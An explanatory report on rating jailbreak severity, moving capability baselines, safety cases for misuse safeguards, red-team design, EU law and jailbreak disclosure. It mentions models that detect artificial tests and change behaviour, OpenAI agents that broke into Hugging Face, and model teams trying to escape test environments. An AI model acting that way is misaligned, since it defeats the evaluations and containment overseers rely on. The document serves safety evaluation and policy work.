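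In Anthropic's draft, raters add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. They can't lower the result, but they can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example if the jailbreak has already exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software. In the Forum's version, raters combine a severity score from the first two questions with a likelihood score from the other two.

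Both kinds of test are also needed to assign the Forum's top score for capability gain. Raters can't judge whether a jailbroken model performs like one without safeguards unless someone has evaluated the model's capabilities with the safeguards removed.

Capability gain matters most on both scales. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other factors. The rating in the Fable 5 case therefore depends heavily on a disputed fact, which is whether the technique gave attackers more than Kimi K2.7 already offered. If it didn't, the jailbreak was CJS-0. If it reliably let attackers find flaws that no other model could find, it would have scored high on capability gain and probably on ease of use, since it required so little skill. With a scale, the two sides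 would have known what to measure, but they would still have had to measure it to resolve their disagreement.

The scales and the developers' capability thresholds also differ in how they treat novices. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers and generally don't address highly skilled groups. Anthropic's capability-gain score gives more weight to output that also helps experts. A jailbreak that helped ten thousand beginners run well-known attacks might therefore get a modest rating, even though that many extra attackers could overwhelm defenders. The Forum lists this cumulative uplift among its open questions.

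A jailbreak technique's rating also leaves out where someone uses it. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak can do more damage in an agent with access to customer records than in a chatbot with no tools. A company that deploys a model would need to assess the possible consequences itself.

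The Forum asked for comments by 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. It also plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks. Those trials should test whether independent raters give the same jailbreak the same score, because raters could interpret terms such as "little effort" and "unrelated kinds of attack" differently.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show how capability gain changes over time. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and the model had found the flaw when no other tool or model could, the attacker would have gained a great deal, and the jailbreak would have a correspondingly serious rating on Anthropic's scale.

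Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating differs because raters compare the output with the tools available at the time. People call this a moving baseline.

The zero applies only to finding the flaw. If the jailbroken model could also break into thousands of unrepaired servers by itself, raters would have to compare that ability with existing tools for mass attacks, and the rating could be quite different. Tom's Hardware gives a similar example for the Forum's framework. Criminals can already pay others to flood a website with traffic until it fails, so a jailbreak that provides an ordinary version of this attack has no capability gain. One that provides a better attack than criminals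 can buy would score higher.

The Forum still expects developers to deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, using their usual policies and the standard ratings for software flaws.

### Is a moving baseline a good idea?

The main argument for a moving baseline is that model developers have limited time and should spend it on jailbreaks that make attackers more dangerous. Blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere burdens defenders and barely slows attackers. Oathout and colleagues give the example of port scanners, which find the open entry points on a network. If a model refuses to explain them, a software developer loses help, while an attacker can ask a more permissive model. Amazon's safety framework already uses a moving baseline, with a cyber threshold that counts only uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools.

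Measuring the baseline is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described it as an open question that might need common practices across the industry. Raters have to choose which other tools to compare and how much effort to put into using them. A weak model may find a flaw after a tester points it to the right file, but that is much weaker evidence of its ability than finding the flaw unaided in a million lines of code. Some tools may also be too expensive or too difficult for the attacker to use. Each of these choices can change a high rating to zero, so raters should date each rating and list the tools they compared.

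A more serious problem is that weak safeguards at one company can lower the ratings of jailbreaks at another. Suppose two developers each sell a model that can write a dangerous new kind of malware, and an easy jailbreak unlocks both. The first developer's raters score the capability gain as zero because attackers can already get the malware from the second model, and the second developer's raters do the same because of the first model. Neither developer then has a reason to fix the jailbreak quickly, and attackers can still get the malware from both models.

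Each rating is correct in a narrow sense, because fixing only one of the models would achieve little, but no rating reflects the large benefit of fixing both. FAR.AI's results suggest that this problem could arise in practice. Its researchers spent an average of only about $58 on queries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach. If those models count as existing tools, the least careful developer sets the baseline against which everyone's models are rated.

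This would also weaken an incentive that seems to work. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes recent improvements in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. Developers are less likely to keep paying for this work if a rival's neglect of safeguards lowers the official severity rating of their own failures.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays researchers for reports of weaknesses in AI, instead uses a scale that gives a technique a higher score if it works on more developers' models. In its worked example, a technique that succeeds on 3 of 5 developers, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers that average 80 per cent for fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. Success on all five developers and all ten models would raise the score to 8.4. With a moving baseline, a technique that worked this widely could reduce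 every developer's rating to zero. But 0DIN's formula has no term for what attackers can do without the technique, so it could give a high score to a jailbreak that yields only what a search engine would.

A moving baseline could keep its advantages if it counted only tools that nobody can withdraw. Scanners, published exploits and open-weight models that people have already downloaded would count. A rival's closed model would not count if an attacker had to jailbreak it first, because its developer could still fix it. Under this rule, Kimi K2.7 would still have lowered the rating of the Fable 5 jailbreak, but the two developers in the malware example could no longer use each other's models as an excuse.

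Even this rule would produce lower ratings as open-weight models improved, while attackers became more dangerous. Tom's Hardware notes that a zero in 2028 will probably not mean the same as a zero in 2026. A capability-gain score measures what one jailbreak adds, so governments that want to know how much damage attackers could do in total need capability evaluations of the best models anyone can access, scored against a fixed set of tasks.

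Some critics object to who is writing the rules. The Forum's executive director describes it as an industry-supported non-profit, and it has a policy against lobbying, according to testimony by the Frontier Model Forum (2026). But its members would rate their own products on its scale. Techzine warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and doubts that Chinese developers would adopt the scheme. Anthropic also published its draft within days of Fable 5's return, and the draft would have given a low rating to the jailbreak that led to the suspension, based on Anthropic's own account of that jailbreak.

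The baseline can also work against the developers who write it. The developer of the most capable model gets the highest ratings, because nothing else on the market can do what its model does, while a developer whose model lags behind can expect zeros. Developers also know more than anyone about how jailbreaks work, so a scale written without them would probably be worse. The greater danger is that a developer applying the scale could get a low score from the start by choosing generous comparisons with other tools, which Anthropic's draft doesn't prevent by forbidding raters to lower a score once they have calculated it. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the tools and run the comparison.

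## Turning test results into a safety argument

A severity rating describes one jailbreak, but a developer about to release a model has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough given every jailbreak that people might find. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can check them. It covers "a given application in a given environment", according to a British defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). A safety case for a chatbot with identity checks and classifiers therefore doesn't cover the same model released as a free download.

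A safety case can rest on capability evaluations if they show that the model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards. Otherwise, it has to rest mainly on the results of adversarial tests.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out such an argument for an imaginary developer. It concludes that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial losses per year. Their 15 nested claims come down to five premises:

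1. The threat model covers the attackers who matter.
2. The red team was at least as able as those attackers.
3. The system that the red team attacked is the one people use.
4. The help that attackers can still get adds a tolerable amount of harm.
5. The developer finds and fixes new attacks in time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes how a developer produces the evidence. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, documents how well they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether all this is enough. In the institute's example, a usage rule that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. A red team can test this requirement, unlike the original rule, which is addressed to users.

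### The attackers and the red team

The attackers in Clymer and colleagues' example have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Only people who work at it for more than two weeks count as making an attempt. These limits keep the testing manageable, but the developer then needs a separate claim that the assistant can't add much risk in any other way, such as by helping experts. The example supports this claim only with experts' reading of the capability evaluations. An argument about novices would not cover the state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations.

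Experts also write the harmful requests for the red team. These requests should represent what a novice would need to ask, which is hard to achieve when there are many routes to the same harm, as in cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks on which safeguards are likely to be weakest, such as writing malware that closely resembles ordinary software. If the red team can't get help with those tasks, it probably can't get help with the rest, but the developer has to support this inference with evidence or expert judgement.

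Theft of the model needs a separate argument, because the institute's principles exclude security against it and a thief with the weights can run the model without most of its safeguards.

The red team's results support the argument only if its members try hard. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with a record of bypassing safeguards and paying them a wage plus a bonus for success. They would drop contractors who do much worse than the others and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, since shareholders gain if the model goes on sale. A public bounty programme would pay other people only for requests they get the model to fulfil.

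The testers may use anything a novice could use, including other AI models, social media and jailbreaks for sale on black markets. They may also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers to particular ones. This makes the test harder for the safeguards than real use, so it errs on the side of caution.

Even so, the premise compares individual testers with individual novices, while a public service is open to everyone at once. Any of the four people who beat Anthropic's public challenge could have shared their method with novices.

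### The system under test

Red teams often attack a system that differs slightly from the product. For example, the product may ban accounts for misuse, but bans would keep interrupting the testers. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have been banned, and add the time needed to get a new account to the time the attack took. A second red team measures how long getting an account takes by trying to get past the identity checks. This team can't lawfully try everything a criminal would, so experts adjust the estimate.

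Safeguard updates cause a similar mismatch between the test and real use. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could get answers to the whole list of requests before the next update, while a novice would need only a few answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

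The premise also requires the model to behave in the test as it does in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons for not worrying about this: a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause large-scale harm, and models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. The second reason now needs new evidence. According to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI says that more powerful models notice signs of an artificial test and change their behaviour to suit what they think developers expect.

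This premise is even harder for a customer to check than for a developer. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found none that covers, from the customer's side, whether a provider serves the model it promised.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

Suppose a red team needs 60 days to get the help that a novice would want. To find out whether that is enough, Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly risk with a formula:

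*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who works for time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for one with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

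In this formula, safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice needs answers to 90 requests and can use three answers a day, so the work takes 30 days with an unguarded model. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, he needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and people who give up sooner never reach it.

Experts have to estimate most of the inputs, including how long criminals would persist. The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, although more people could try after hearing of an easy jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make each one conservative. They call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but prefer it to having no model. That seems right, as long as anyone who quotes the output also gives the inputs.

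### Responding in time

Tests before release can't rule out new jailbreaks, so the argument also relies on a promise to keep testing afterwards and to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary.

Clymer and colleagues arbitrarily chose a response time of one month, then simulated a sudden universal jailbreak to see whether that would be fast enough. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices need a long time to turn answers into harm. A month would be far too slow for a harm that takes only a few days, and they leave that problem unsolved. Much cyber misuse could be that fast, since someone who gets working ransomware can use it the next day.

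### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people a year would like to misuse an assistant in some serious way. An unguarded model would enable 2 per cent of them, or 20 people, to succeed where they would otherwise have failed. The red team reports that getting round the safeguards takes 200 hours, and experts judge that only 5 per cent of the 1,000, or 50 people, would put in that much extra work. If those 50 succeed at the same 2 per cent rate, one case of misuse a year remains. The developer has decided to tolerate no more than two, so it releases the assistant.

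The red team then turns out to have overstated the effort an attack takes. An attacker with a better method needs 20 hours, which 40 per cent of the would-be misusers are willing to spend. That leaves eight cases, four times the limit. The table compares this error with errors in the other premises.

| What was wrong | Calculation | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 × 2% × 5% | 1 |
| The threat model left out 50 skilled attackers, who all persist and 10% of whom succeed | 1 + 50 × 10% | 6 |
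| The red team overstated the effort, and 40% persist | 1,000 × 2% × 40% | 8 |
| One misuser in ten reaches the model through a service that has no safeguards | 900 × 2% × 5% + 100 × 2% | 2.9 |
| The unguarded model helps twice as many people succeed | 1,000 × 4% × 5% | 2 |
| A jailbreak that anyone can use stays open for a month | 11/12 × 1 + 1/12 × 20 | About 2.6 |

The conclusion depends most on the premise about the red team. Doubling any of the three numbers in the basic calculation would double the result, but the whole reduction from 20 cases to one comes from the estimate that only 5 per cent persist. If the true figure is above 10 per cent, the developer has exceeded its limit.

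The figure is also easy to get wrong. The red team measures how many hours it takes to break the safeguards, but experts have to guess how many criminals would keep trying for that long. The measured hours could quite possibly be off by a factor of ten, because static attacks and bored testers both make safeguards look stronger than they are.

The threat model could matter more if the numbers were different. If it had left out 100 skilled attackers instead of 50, they would have added ten cases, bringing the total to 11.

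Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of five premises should be only about 59 per cent sure that all five are true, if errors in them are unrelated. But the errors are often related. For example, a jailbreak posted online makes the red team's estimate too high and tests the developer's response at the same time.

### How developers use safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

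OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the account describes three stages: research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Outside parties also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that the safety case process requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that OpenAI says this slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed.

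After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to argue that its own models would not escape or act against instructions, even without a malicious user. This is a different danger from the one in Clymer and colleagues' example, so the argument needs different premises. Teams of models now serve as the red team and try to break out of the test environment. The response can also be much faster than for a jailbreak of a public product, which the developer first has to discover. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

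EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has sometimes delayed the release of models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But outsiders can't check the premises of a safety case from a description of the review process.

### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to carry out adversarial testing. They must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

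The article doesn't specify a tolerable attack success rate, a minimum budget or the skill of the attackers. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, is more detailed. If a signatory's decision to accept a risk depends on particular safeguards, it must test whether attackers can get round them and consider how the safeguards' effectiveness may change. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for evaluators and found none.

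These requirements match several premises of a safety case, but the provider still chooses the threat model and, within limits, how much risk to accept. In May 2026 OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). The framework notes that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers of a safety case from such a company therefore need to know which definition it uses, because an assistant could stay within the risk limit under one definition and exceed it under the other.

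### Who may test, and what they may publish

The developer usually chooses the threat model, hires the red team and decides when to stop testing, and it earns money if the model is judged safe enough. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends that third parties either gather evidence themselves or assess the developer's evidence. It also wants developers to show third parties the finished safety argument and perhaps publish a redacted version.

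In November 2026 OpenAI admitted four outside organisations as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and can talk to staff. OpenAI says the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls.

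Critics had expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

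Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how much an assessor can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. Readers can therefore learn that evidence is missing, which is much better than not being told, though they still can't judge that evidence.

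The first assessments also concern how OpenAI's models behave during training and internal use. They can check whether the models work against the company, but they don't test how well its public products resist jailbreaks.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer that promises to fix new attacks quickly has to hear about them. In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, complain that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, either exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which researchers report ordinary security flaws or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical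 weapon, but he got only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. The developers grade the reports themselves, often by rules the researcher can't see, and a low grade protects their reputation.

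Researchers outside these programmes also risk legal trouble. Trying to get harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, and the promises not to sue that protect people who report ordinary security flaws may not apply to jailbreaks. The EU Code offers some protection, though someone who finds a jailbreak by chance can't count on it. Its signatories must give some independent evaluators free access and must not retaliate against them for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, including the company's procedure for responsible disclosure.

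Developers have reasons for restricting publication. Criminals could use a jailbreak before the model's developer fixes it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. Some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive, and a precise description of a safeguard helps people get round it. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme because fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this reason, since some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

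The danger to the public justifies delaying disclosure of a jailbreak, but it only weakly justifies permanent silence after the jailbreak is repaired. Some danger can remain because the same technique may work on another company's model. That is a reason to keep the exact prompts private, but also to warn the other company, which a strict confidentiality agreement can forbid.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want published grading rules, year-round programmes and eventually an independent body that receives reports, grades them and warns every affected developer. CERT/CC, a US centre, has coordinated repairs of software flaws in this way since 1988. Both do research that would benefit from these changes, but their main request is modest.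 Anthropic has already met much of it for cyber jailbreaks. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme that anyone can join without a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other companies.

### The charge of false reassurance

A sceptic can accept that red teams find real faults and still think their work reassures people more than it should. The developer announces that the model withstood expert attack if the red team finds nothing, or repairs any faults it finds and announces that the process works. The model goes on sale either way, so the test did not affect the decision to release it. A safety case could make matters worse by turning a chain of guesses into a figure such as "one case a year", which looks like a measurement.

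OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers tests in which AI agents search for bad behaviour in the company's models. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI warns the results depend on the searchers' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

A developer can answer the complaint about its decision by stating beforehand which result would stop the release. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer does this by setting its risk limit before it tests. The developer in the invented example could announce that it will not release the assistant if the red team needs fewer than, say, 150 hours to succeed. If testers then report 20 hours and the developer releases the assistant anyway, everyone can see that the result didn't affect the decision.

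Tests with a limited budget can still show whether a repair helped. OpenAI tested whether attackers could recover its models' hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy without the same safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated adaptive attacks succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. The company ran this test itself, and a different kind of attack might do better. Still, such a large drop is good evidence that the newer system resists this kind of attack much better than the old one.

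A ranking of models by how hard they are to break can be right even when the absolute estimates are badly wrong. If real attackers break two models ten times as fast as the red team did, the order of the two models stays the same. The ranking can be wrong if the red team missed a type of attack that works on only one of them, so the team needs to try varied attacks.

A company can use a ranking to choose between two assistants, but a developer whose model could help someone kill thousands of people needs to know roughly how many cases of misuse would remain, because even the best-defended model on the market might allow eight cases.
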